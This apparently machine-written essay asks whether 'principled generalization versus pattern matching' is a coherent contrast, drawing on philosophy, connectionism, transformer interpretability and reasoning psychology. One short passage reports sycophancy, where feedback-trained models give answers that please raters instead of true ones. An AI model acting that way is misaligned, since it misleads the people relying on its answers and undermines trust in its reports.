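# Whether the contrast between principled generalization and pattern matching is coherent

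## What the contrast says and where it is used

Principled generalization and pattern matching are two ways of using old cases to handle a new one. A person or machine that generalizes on principle has grasped a rule, and perhaps the reason for it, and works out what the rule requires in a new situation. A pattern matcher looks for the old case most like the new one and repeats its answer. Teachers use the contrast to distinguish a student who understands fractions from one who has memorized the worked examples. In recent years, critics of artificial intelligence have argued that people apply rules on principle, while large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only match patterns.

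### A rule about dogs

A restaurant has a sign on its door: "No dogs permitted." The owner put it up to stop noisy pets disturbing the customers. One diner arrives with a noisy dog. Another, who is blind, has a quiet guide dog. Then comes someone with a squawking parrot, and after that someone with no animal at all. (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, put cases like these to people and to language models, and the four here adapt theirs.)

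A rule, such as the one on the sign, is a general standard that settles what to do, or how to classify something, in every case of some kind. A principle is a rule together with the reason for it. A waiter who has only read the sign has a rule, and one who also knows that noisy pets are the reason for it has a principle. The rule's text covers dogs but its purpose concerns noise, so they apply to different animals. A waiter who applies the rule literally will object to the noisy dog and the guide dog, and to nothing else. One who applies it according to its purpose will object to the noisy dog and the parrot, and will seat the guide dog.

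Surface matching differs from both, and its result depends on what the matcher saw earlier. Suppose a new waiter has never read the sign and has learned the job by watching a colleague. All week the colleague turned away parties with barking dogs, every dog on a leather lead, and seated everyone else. The new waiter has learned to go by the leads. Today the noisy dog is on a lead, the guide dog wears a stiff harness with a handle, and the parrot sits on a shoulder.

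| Case | Surface matching (by leads) | Literal application | Purposive application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy dog | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Quiet guide dog | Does not | Breaks the rule | Does not |
| Squawking parrot | Does not | Does not | Breaks the rule |
| No animal | Does not | Does not | Does not |

The waiter who goes by leads agrees with the literal waiter in three cases out of four, and with the purposive waiter in three out of four. An onlooker might credit this waiter with a humane exception for guide dogs. The mistake shows only when the lead varies by itself. The waiter seats the noisy dog if it is off its lead and turns away a diner who has left the dog at home but is still holding the lead, although the rule's text and purpose both require the opposite in each case.

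The lead is a surface feature, one that can change without changing what the rule requires. A feature is superficial only relative to some rule. If the sign read "Dogs must be on a lead", the lead would determine whether an owner was following the rule.

### Language models, training and generalization

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To write a reply, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on a huge set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The program predicts the next word of a real passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. This is repeated over a vast body of writing. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes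 a New York Times demonstration that used a very small model and texts ranging from Shakespeare to Star Trek. During training, the model's output went from random characters to English words in a nonsensical order, and then to mostly grammatical sentences.

A later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgments of the model's answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes it as shifting the model's probabilities toward answers that people find desirable. A known side effect is sycophancy, in which models give answers that appeal to the people judging them instead of true ones. This is the same problem as with the leads. Pleasing the judge and being right mostly went together during training, and the model learned to please the judge.

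A model might learn about dogs in restaurants from stories in which the dog waits outside, or from raters who marked down a reply in which the dog was seated inside. Either way it learns from examples, much like the waiter who learned by watching. The comparison is imperfect because a model's training text also contains many rules, and people explaining and arguing over them.

Generalization is how a trained system handles cases that were not in its training. Nunes and colleagues compare it to an exam. If the teacher reuses the homework questions, a good mark could come from memory or from learning, so new questions on the same material give much better evidence of learning. But a system can generalize without doing so on principle. The waiter who goes by leads can respond to any new party. Dogs, barking and leads arrived together all week, so the week's examples were consistent with several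 ways of handling new parties and could not by themselves determine which one the waiter adopted.

### What critics deny

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, used the contrast in May 2026, in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. People who think about a moral dilemma, on this account, draw on norms, social expectations, emotions and intuitions about harm and fairness, and they imagine how things might have gone otherwise. A model can reproduce the vocabulary of duty and rights, and the "if-then" sentences too, but "the process behind it is pattern completion". In one of the experiments behind the essay, 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. Even where the conclusions were similar, the models' justifications followed patterns in language, while the people appealed to outside facts,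 earlier events or experience. This is thinner support than the conclusion needs. A justification that a model writes is more text, and may reveal little about how the model reached its rating. (Nunes and colleagues regard people and models alike as unreliable introspectors.)

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, states the denial more technically. The paper treats a language model as a fixed function from a limited stretch of preceding text to probabilities for the next word (a finite-order Markov kernel). If this is right, answers that look reasoned come from statistical regularities in that function rather than from an explicit logical mechanism, and nothing guarantees that they will be consistent with one another.

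Other critics start from models' failures. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) notes that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and that minor formatting changes can drastically change accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. It concludes only that apparent reasoning may be the retrieval of trained responses by their surface features. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) illustrates this suspicion with a model that infers that a knocked-over glass may break, but does so only because "glass" and "break" often occur together. The paper also finds close human analogs for many such failures. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reject the contrast itself and call pattern matching an ingredient of intelligence.

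Critics could once point to models' poor results in mathematics, but they no longer can. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the formal version runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. De Toffoli and Duede replied in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and gain understanding from. Their objection would apply no matter how many more theorems the models proved.

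Critics say similar things about norms. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models protect personal information, includes a questionnaire that psychologists wrote to measure how much people value privacy. The paper warns that models "do not possess internal values or goals in the psychological sense". On this view, a model that agrees with an item has only produced text that expresses a norm. Yet the next paragraph describes the questionnaire as a way to find out which norms a model "has internalized through training and alignment". Both statements can be true only if a system can internalize a norm without holding any value, which at least needs explaining.

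### Why it matters for calling a norm internalized

The word "internalized" has a stronger and a weaker sense. *Governance by Design* (2026) takes the stronger sense from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, for whom people who have internalized a norm conform because doing so has come to satisfy their own motivations, and not merely because others would punish them. Anagnou and Salge's *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), which studies norms in groups of AI agents, uses a sense closer to persistence, in which an internalized norm outlasts the rewards and punishments that once kept it in place. For example, a waiter who has internalized a rule against dogs still turns them away when the manager is on holiday.

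A trained model meets the thin condition almost automatically, because its weights stay the same once training stops and nobody rewards or penalizes it any longer. (Anagnou and Salge would be slower to grant this, since they set apart regularities that were socially maintained elsewhere, among the people who wrote the training text.) But the waiter who goes by leads meets it too, and will go on refusing leads for years without a manager watching. Persistence shows that something was learned, but not whether it was the rule. To say that a model has internalized "No dogs permitted", and not some feature that happened to go with it in training, we need a version of the contrast that is clear enough to apply.

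Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that models have learned to talk about moral principles without adopting them. They gave six moral dilemmas to 13 models and had another model sort more than 600 responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment up to universal ethical principles. About 86% of the responses fell in the top two stages, where about 20% of people typically fall. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and argue that feedback training rewards talk of rights and universal principles whether or not the model has internalized any. Their stronger evidence is that some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage, though for most models reasons and choices broadly agreed. Their weaker evidence is that each model scored at nearly the same stage on every dilemma.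 They count this as rigidity, but a system that really held a few general principles might score the same way.

The contrast matters in practice to AI developers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the company wants the model to behave. The previous version was a list of standalone principles. The new one also gives reasons, because the company wants models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", and following rules mechanically can work out badly in situations nobody foresaw. It keeps a few fixed rules for the highest-stakes cases. Claude uses the document to write training material for later models, including sample conversations, responses and rankings of responses. The reasons therefore reach those models as examples, and a critic can still ask whether the models learned the principles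 or only match patterns in the examples.

The philosopher Joshua May wrote a paper in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere on how to test for moral competence. In an interview with the UAB Reporter (2026), May gives a higher-stakes example, the allocation of organ transplants. Before anyone relies on a model for this, May and the co-authors want evidence that its answers rest on morally relevant considerations, since that is likely to be the best evidence that it will behave reliably at scale. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an obstacle to getting this evidence, the "facsimile problem": it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. May thinks that current systems lack moral competence and that future ones might have it.

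### Three claims in one

The claim that people apply rules on principle and models match patterns can mean at least three things. The Scientific American essay covers all three in a few paragraphs. It says that models often match human responses, that the process behind the responses is different, and that a model cannot serve the purpose of judgment because it cannot represent truth.

The first version of the contrast is about mechanism. It holds that what happens inside a person who applies the restaurant rule differs in kind from what happens inside a model. Højer argues this, as does the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training text, somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Kambhampati does not deny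 that the models work. Two systems can use different mechanisms and always give the same answers, like a person and a pocket calculator adding up the same bill. The question is what process produces the verdict in a model, what process produces it in a person, and whether the two differ in kind. Critics more often take the process in a person for granted.

A purely behavioral claim is that principled application and surface matching give different answers in some possible cases, as they do for the dog off its lead, and that people and models fall on different sides, whatever mechanism produces their answers. Nunes and colleagues use a similar standard, under which a competent system's responses change with relevant differences and hold steady under irrelevant ones. May's example is lying to a spouse, which people disapprove of unless it protects a surprise party, whatever the day of the week.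 Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Mechanism may still matter as evidence about untried cases, which is roughly why the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in the same essay, wants the right answer for the right reason. The behavioral question is a separate one about which changes to a case distinguish principled application from surface matching, and how models and people each respond to those changes.

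The claim about correctness has the least to do with test scores. A waiter who knows the rule against dogs and lets in a barking terrier has made a mistake and can recognize it when shown the sign, while a waiter who only checks for leads and seats a terrier without one has followed that habit and is mistaken only by someone else's standard. Gubelmann (2026), in *Putting reasons back into reasoning*, uses this difference to define reasoning as moving from one claim to another because one takes the first to be a good reason for the second. Gubelmann imagines 400,000 pairs of sentences in which a pair is contradictory exactly when its first sentence contains a negation and its second does not. A model that has learned only to look for the negation labels the contradictions in that collection as reliably as a person who understands contradiction, but Gubelmann still denies that it infers anything.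 The definition is partly another claim about mechanism, since the reason has to cause the step. It adds the requirement that one take something to be a good reason, which also excludes some human thinking, since Gubelmann counts people's fast, associative judgments as guessing.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a similar distinction about research in which models predict their own behavior or describe tendencies they acquired in training. Such findings are causal and do not establish that the models follow rules intentionally or take part in giving and asking for reasons. Establishing that would require something that makes an answer the system's own misapplication of a rule, rather than just an output that an onlooker dislikes. It is not obvious what that is or whether training on examples could supply it.

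## The argument that applying a rule is completing a pattern

Some psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers argue that a person applying a rule is completing a pattern. On their view, a waiter who has read "No dogs permitted" and turns away a terrier has completed a pattern, although a more abstract one than the one completed by a colleague who turns away anyone holding a leather lead. Critics who say that language models only complete patterns usually assume that a person applying a rule does something else. If the critics are wrong about this, there may be no difference in kind between what happens in the waiter and what happens in a model. The argument against them has six steps.

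1. To apply a rule to a case, a person must recognize the case as one that the rule's terms cover. The waiter has to see that the animal at the door is a dog.
2. Another rule can sometimes help, such as a definition of "dog". But then the waiter has to recognize that the animal fits the definition.
3. People do apply rules, and they do not work through an endless series of rules first. At some point they recognize a case without consulting a rule.
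4. Recognizing a case in this way is completing a pattern. The person has learned from earlier cases what goes with what, and supplies the missing part of the new one.
5. Every application of a rule therefore includes the completion of a pattern.
6. So applying a rule is completing a pattern, and it is a mistake to contrast the two.

### The regress

The first three steps appear in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant called the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule "judgment", and argued that no set of rules could replace it, because instructions for applying a rule would be more rules, and applying those would take judgment again. He concluded that people can practice judgment but can't be taught it. He noted that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, sometimes for lack of training on examples. He thought the main use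 of examples was to sharpen judgment.

Lewis Carroll's version, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), is about inference. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts this too but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on. However many rules of inference the tortoise accepts as premises, it still has to infer the conclusion from them.

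In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil who has learned to count up in twos reaches 1000 and continues with 1004, 1008, 1012, believing that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can restate the rule, but the pupil may interpret the restatement just as oddly. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it and that shows in what people do from case to case. (Saul Kripke later drew a more skeptical conclusion, about whether any fact settles which rule the pupil was following.)

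These arguments show that applying a rule must involve something besides consulting rules, but they don't show what. A pocket calculator adds 3 and 5 without consulting a rule or having learned sums from examples. Its circuits carry out the addition. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use calculators as their example of a machine that does not work by matching patterns, because a calculator uses the same procedure whatever the numbers are, so one that can add 3 + 5 can also add 5 + 3. A brain might contain operations like that, in which case the regress would end in them and the fourth step would be false. Whether the regress ends in learned pattern completion is a question about psychology, and the regress itself is no evidence that it does.

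### The case for pattern completion

Howard Margolis, who taught public policy at the University of Chicago, defended the fourth step in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987). He argued that thinking is pattern recognition and not a logical process at all. Massaro's review of the book highlights the thesis that psychologists should reduce rule-following to pattern recognition, and not the reverse. Margolis placed thinking on a ladder of seven rungs. It starts with the simple feedback that steers a moth toward a light, then rises through pattern recognition, learning, choice, judgment, and reasoning, which is judgment with language added, to logic and mathematics. On his account, a new ability can appear on the ladder without a radically new kind of brain structure. The basic act throughout is "jumping", or settling on an interpretation after taking in only some of the cues.

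Massaro, a psychologist, liked the general idea but thought it could fit any result. Margolis explained people's answers to a well-known logic puzzle by describing everyday situations in which each answer would be sensible. One can describe such a situation for any answer, right or wrong, so the explanation does not predict which answer people will give.

If thinking is recognition, it is puzzling that people can do mathematics. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986), in *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, proposed that people do it by recognizing a small familiar pattern, writing down what completes it, and then recognizing the next pattern in what they have written. Hardly anyone can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance. But people who have been to school can write one number under the other and see that a 6 goes beneath the 3 and the 2 on the right. Once they have written the 6,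 they can see the next step, and so on until they reach 281,946. With practice, they can do easy problems by imagining the page. Logic can work in the same way. Someone who draws a circle for the As inside a larger circle for the Bs, and a circle for the Cs outside both, can see that no A is a C.

In *Connectionism and the Mind*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) describe how they tried to get a small network to learn logic by recognition. The idea came from a logic course in which struggling students copied out a template for each form of argument, compared new problems with the templates, and gradually stopped needing them. They trained the network on twelve forms, six valid and six invalid. One valid form is "If p, then q; p; therefore q", and its invalid partner is "If p, then q; q; therefore p". Putting different letters and negations into the forms gave 576 problems, and for each one the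 network had to identify the form and classify the argument as valid or invalid. After training on 192 problems, it answered 139 of another 192 correctly, where guessing would have given about 24. After training on both sets, it answered 161 of the last 192 correctly, or 84%, which they thought comparable to their average students' performance.

The network is a poor model of how people learn logic. It needed 576,000 training trials for the first set of problems alone, while even slow students need a few hundred. It shows only that a system can handle a small, fixed stock of arguments largely by recognition. Bechtel's experience as a teacher bears more directly on people, though it is one person's impression. When explaining to a class why one step in a proof was better than another, Bechtel often felt that the explanation was invented after the fact. The next proof would present a similar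 situation in which a different step looked better. On this account, an expert has learned to recognize which step to take, and comes up with the reasons later.

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied the idea to ethics in works including *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998). A network that learns to sort examples divides its possible internal states into regions. Typical cases, or prototypes, lie near the middle of each region, and the network classifies a new case by the region in which it lands. Churchland thought that moral education works the same way. Children who have met many instances of sharing, cheating and bullying acquire a prototype of each, and they see an act as cheating when it activates the cheating prototype. In his view, the moral rules people can state are rough summaries of a skill too detailed to put into words.

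This account fits an experienced waiter who sees at a glance that a guide dog is not the kind of dog the owner had in mind. It is a worse fit for a new waiter who reads the sign on the first morning and applies the rule correctly to the first dog that arrives. The new waiter has prototypes of dogs but, having never seen anyone turned away, has no prototypes of forbidden diners.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, account for rules that people learn by hearing or reading them. They model a person as having something like a language model in the brain, which continues whatever sequence of perceptions and memories is currently in mind. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on a table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple, and in the theory this prediction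 is also her decision. If she also remembers the sentence "It is forbidden to eat apples", the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The theory explains deduction in the same way. After "Socrates is a man" and "All men are mortal", the likely continuation is "Socrates is mortal".

In this theory, people can hold a norm in two ways. An explicit norm has an agreed wording, and people follow it by recalling it, as they would the rules of a card game that someone has just explained. An implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, has no agreed wording and is stored in the connections of the predictor itself. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one. A person who forgot the rule early on would stop the behavior, but one who forgot it after enough practice would continue. So two waiters could both be completing patterns and still respond differently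 when the owner changes the sign. The one who recalls its words can adapt the same day, while the one who acts from long habit may not.

Leibo and colleagues want readers to judge their theory by its usefulness, and they decline to say that it describes how people "really are". That is reasonable for modelers, but the fourth step of the argument needs more than a useful theory, because it is about what people really do.

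Some of the best evidence that pattern completion can be deep comes from language models. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in English passages with random strings, but kept the word order, the grammatical endings, and small words such as "the" and "with". One sentence became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which by itself could be about almost anything. Given the surrounding paragraph, which was also mostly nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair". From a similar passage about American law, Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the point that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, although it misread a remark about medical devices as being about cigarettes.

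No model could have looked up "dwushed", so the translations must come from relations between the words at many levels at once. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that language is "patterns all the way down". By analogy, they think that people read blurred or scrambled text by the same kind of process, though they grant that people seem to be worse than models at the nonsense passages. The models also make mistakes. Gemini's translation of a sports report turned a player's years of "relative mediocrity" into years of "steady growth". A likely word is often good enough when someone is guessing at a damaged text, but a person applying a rule needs the answer that the rule requires, which may not be the likely one.

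### How a network completes an abstract pattern

Researchers can directly observe how a language model completes some simple patterns. Most current models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which compare the current position in the text with earlier positions and bring forward information from those that match best. The information a head brings forward can differ from the information it compares, and more complicated circuits depend on this.

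The best-known circuit is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as predicting B when given a text of the form A B … A. Suppose a story mentions someone called Dorla Pesk, a name found nowhere in the training text, and "Dorla" appears again some pages later. The next word should be "Pesk". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first, nothing at the position of "Pesk" indicates which word came before it, so a search for "Dorla" would not lead there. A head in the first layer copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "Pesk" now contains information about "Dorla". When "Dorla" appears again, a head in the second layer searches for that information, finds it at the position of "Pesk", and makes "Pesk" more probable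 as the next word.

A model can also learn that "Jordan" often follows "Michael", which helps only with that name. The induction head is a general procedure, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and works for names that were not in the model's training data. The match need not be exact. In an example from *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a sentence about a cat that sat on the mat is followed by one that begins "The dog", and "dog" can cue an induction head to repeat the sequence. Larger models depend on these circuits. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled a few induction heads in two models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, nearly to the level of guessing.

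Still, an induction head mostly repeats what has already followed a word. Consider this series, with the last word missing:

lamp river lamp, sugar tax sugar, cloud fork …

The answer is "cloud", since each group has the form ABA. An induction head would find no earlier "fork" to match. Associations from training would not help either, because the words were chosen at random. The task requires abstract pattern completion, which means producing a response from learned regularities over roles and relations, whatever items fill them.

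Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, an open model, problems of this form and of the form ABB. The model got 95% right, and they traced its answers to three groups of attention heads that act one after another.

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within a group. At the second "lamp" they find a match in the first "lamp". What they bring forward is mainly the position of the earlier word, first in its group, and not the word itself. The third word of every ABA group therefore receives the same label, which we can call A.
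2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict the next label. At the gap after "fork" they draw on the third words of the finished groups. Both have the label A, so the prediction is another A.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, turn the label back into a word. In the unfinished group the word with the role A is "cloud".

To test this account, Yang and colleagues constructed pairs of texts in which the same words had different roles. The series above would be paired with the ABB series "river lamp lamp, tax sugar sugar, fork cloud …". The third words are still "lamp" and "sugar", and the right answer is still "cloud", but "lamp" now has the role B. The researchers copied the activity of symbol abstraction heads, or of symbolic induction heads, from the run on the ABB text into the run on the ABA text. The model shifted toward "fork", the B of the ABA text's last group,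 as expected if those heads carried roles. If they carried words, the answer should have stayed "cloud". Disabling the most influential heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers disabled the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same effect.

The tests covered only one model and two patterns, and the researchers ran the transplants on just 20 of the problems that the model had answered correctly. The labels were also imperfect, because the first two kinds of head still carried some information about the particular words. But the basic finding is hard to reconcile with surface matching, because the words were arbitrary and their roles mostly determined the answer.

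### The objection from variables

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks of this general kind could not explain human thought. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, they based this on three observations about people. Anyone who can think that Joan loves the florist can also think that the florist loves Joan. People can understand indefinitely many new sentences. And someone who can infer "it is a cow" from "it is a brown cow" can make inferences of the same form about other things. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained these abilities by supposing that thoughts have parts and that the mind operates on thoughts according to how their parts fit together. For example, the inference from "P and Q" to "P" works whatever statements fill the variables P and Q, even long ones that contain "and" themselves. They argued that networks have patterns of activity but no parts that could be rearranged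 in this way.

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus describes a network that learned to copy binary numbers. It was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When it received 1111, it answered 1110. People who see such examples tend to conclude that the output is always the same as the input. The network had learned what to do with each digit separately, and the last digit had always been 0. Infants seem to do better. In an experiment that Marcus and colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-olds listened to sequences such as "ga ti ga" and then heard sequences of new syllables. They attended longer to the ones that broke the pattern. Because the syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on associations between particular sounds, and Marcus inferred that they had a rule with variables.

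Llama3-70B passed the same kind of test, using a circuit with something like variables in the middle. Yang and colleagues describe the result as partly supporting each side. It counts against the claim that a system must have symbol-processing machinery built in, since the circuit emerged in training. The transformer's design may have helped, because attention already compares items with one another and can select by one feature while retrieving another. But the result supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's deeper claim that abstract reasoning needs symbol processing of some kind, because the network completed the pattern by assigning roles to words and operating on the roles.

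Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated a result like this. They held that a network with the right kind of parts would merely implement a symbol system, much as one can build the same calculator from different components. Networks share several features with human minds, such as withstanding damage and noise and blurring the line between cases that follow a rule and exceptions to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a suitably implemented symbol system could have these features too. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* reports that connectionists, who model the mind with networks, doubted this. The circuit in Llama3-70B gives the connectionists some support, because its labels carry traces of the words, whereas a variable in a textbook symbol system carries no trace of what fills it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain content effects, which are changes in accuracy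 caused by a problem's subject matter when its logical form stays the same. People show content effects too, so Yang and colleagues think that the brain may also process symbols only approximately.

On this account, rules of this kind need variables, but the variables do not have to be perfect or innate. The experiment did not test everything Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. They were equally concerned with statements nested inside other statements, and an ABA group has only three places, with no parts within parts.

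The most useful lesson for the argument about rules is that one process can both complete a pattern and operate on variables. Each head only compares items and brings information forward, but together the heads carry out a procedure that applies to any words. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report a similar result for the logic problems. Another group trained a slightly different network on them and could read rules off its internal units. Some were standard rules of logic, and others were the network's own, such as treating an argument containing "or" as valid if nothing else stood out.

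### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if the fourth step is true and every application of a rule includes pattern completion, it does not follow that applying a rule is only pattern completion. In long multiplication, each step may be recognizing a familiar pattern, but the method gives the right answer for any two numbers only because of how the steps are arranged. Someone who forgets to shift the rows to the left, but recognizes the same small products as someone who follows the method, will get 4,116 for 343 × 822 instead of 281,946.

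Supporters of the argument accept much of this. Rumelhart and colleagues say that pattern matching alone cannot solve the problem and that people also need to be able to write things down and work on what they have written. They also allow that inventing a new notation may take a kind of abstract thinking that their account leaves out. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas credit numerals, diagrams, maps and language with extending what a pattern-matching mind can do. A defender could reply that people also learn the arrangement of the steps by completing patterns. That may well be true, but it would explain only how people come to follow the method, and there would still be a difference between following it and not following it.

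This helps critics of language models less than one might expect. If the arrangement of the steps turns recognition into rule-following, a model can have that arrangement too. It can write out an intermediate result, take it in as part of the text, and continue from there. Leibo and colleagues suggest that telling a model to think step by step works for the same reason that taking small steps helps people, because each small problem has an answer the system can recognize.

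A second weakness is that "pattern" can change meaning partway through the argument. The waiter who goes by leads completes a pattern, and so does Llama3-70B when it answers "cloud", but the waiter responds to a feature that the rule makes irrelevant, while the model responds mostly to roles and largely ignores which words fill them. Critics who say that models merely match patterns usually mean something like what the waiter does, whereas supporters of the argument who say that people complete patterns need only mean something like what the model's circuit does. Confusing these two senses can make it seem that people have been shown to apply rules by surface matching, or that a model must be using abstract patterns because people do. The argument supports neither conclusion. At most it shows that the phrase "pattern completion" is too broad to separate principled generalization from its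 imitation. A critic can still claim that models respond to the wrong features, and researchers can test that claim one feature at a time.

The two meanings are also ends of a scale. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas took a Reddit post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw and turned it into nonsense. OpenAI's o3 model took the nonsense version to be about the flavor enhancer MSG, but it kept the structure: a shopper, a puzzling product, and conflicting advice. When the researchers restored one phrase, "the Netherlands", the model produced a question about whether Dutch smoked beef counts as raw meat. It had combined the abstract shape of the story with particular knowledge about Dutch food. This mixture helps in translation, but it could cause errors in applying a strict rule, because the rule may make that sort of particular knowledge irrelevant.

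The last worry is that the argument makes "pattern completion" broad enough to cover any computation. Leibo and colleagues want to show that pattern completion can explain whatever a theory of reward-seeking can explain. They imagine a text that states the goal of a game, describes its current state, and asks what the player does next. They say a "sufficiently powerful" predictor will continue with the best move. No doubt it will, but a sufficiently powerful predictor can do anything that can be described in words, and calling its work pattern completion doesn't explain how it gets the answer. The word "rule" can be used just as broadly. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that every network follows rules in a broad sense, because some formula always determines how its units respond to their inputs. If every computation is pattern completion, critics who say that models merely complete patterns haven't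 distinguished them from anything else that computes, and the reply that people do it too is equally uninformative.

To avoid this, a supporter of the argument has to say what would not count as pattern completion. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas do so by contrasting people with calculators, which makes their view testable. A calculator's accuracy at addition does not depend on whether the numbers are familiar. If people apply rules by completing learned patterns, their accuracy should depend on familiarity, even when the rule is simple, they can state it perfectly, and it applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar cases.

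## How people apply rules they know

Unlike a calculator, people applying a rule they know are usually affected by what the problem is about and whether they have met one like it before. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1960s. The effect ranges from a delay of less than a tenth of a second to nearly everyone giving the wrong answer, though for a few rules it is hard to find any effect at all.

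Much of the early evidence came from studies of logical reasoning. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students whether conclusions followed from premises. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that is obviously true. Students accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Their answers depended on believability as well as validity, although believability has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows.

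Peter Wason's selection task, the logic puzzle that Margolis tried to explain, shows a larger content effect. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or just A. Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, replaced the letters and numbers with drinks and ages, and asked students to check that everyone drinking beer was over 19. About 73% chose the right cards, whereas none did with letters and numbers. But the drinking version also changed the task from finding out whether a rule was true to looking for people who broke one.

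### Everyday problems

People might do better on matters they deal with every day. Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested this in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas wrote the defense of pattern matching.) They wrote 433 short problems about ordinary events, each with a gap to fill from two possible answers. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. In January 2025, 142 people each answered 55 problems online and got 71% right on average, where guessing would give 50%.

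Someone who understands that turning around does not change compass directions should do equally well whether a problem mentions Chicago or a painting. But people answered 64% of compass problems correctly when they were about distant things, such as cities, and 58% when they were about nearby things, such as paintings. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions. If so, people should find it easier to judge whether something is in front of or behind someone when it is nearby. Studdiford and Lupyan report this result in their discussion, but their figures show the opposite, with 75% correct for distant things and 67% for nearby ones. Their explanation therefore fits only the compass results.

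In other problems, changing a single noun had much larger effects. One problem asked whether coffee on the table would get warmer or colder after Ali turned on the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan count "colder" as correct because the coffee is not on the stove, and 79% of people chose it. When stew replaced coffee in the problem, fewer than 1% did. People were also twice as likely to think that an empty teapot would wet the table if knocked over as to think that an empty jar would.

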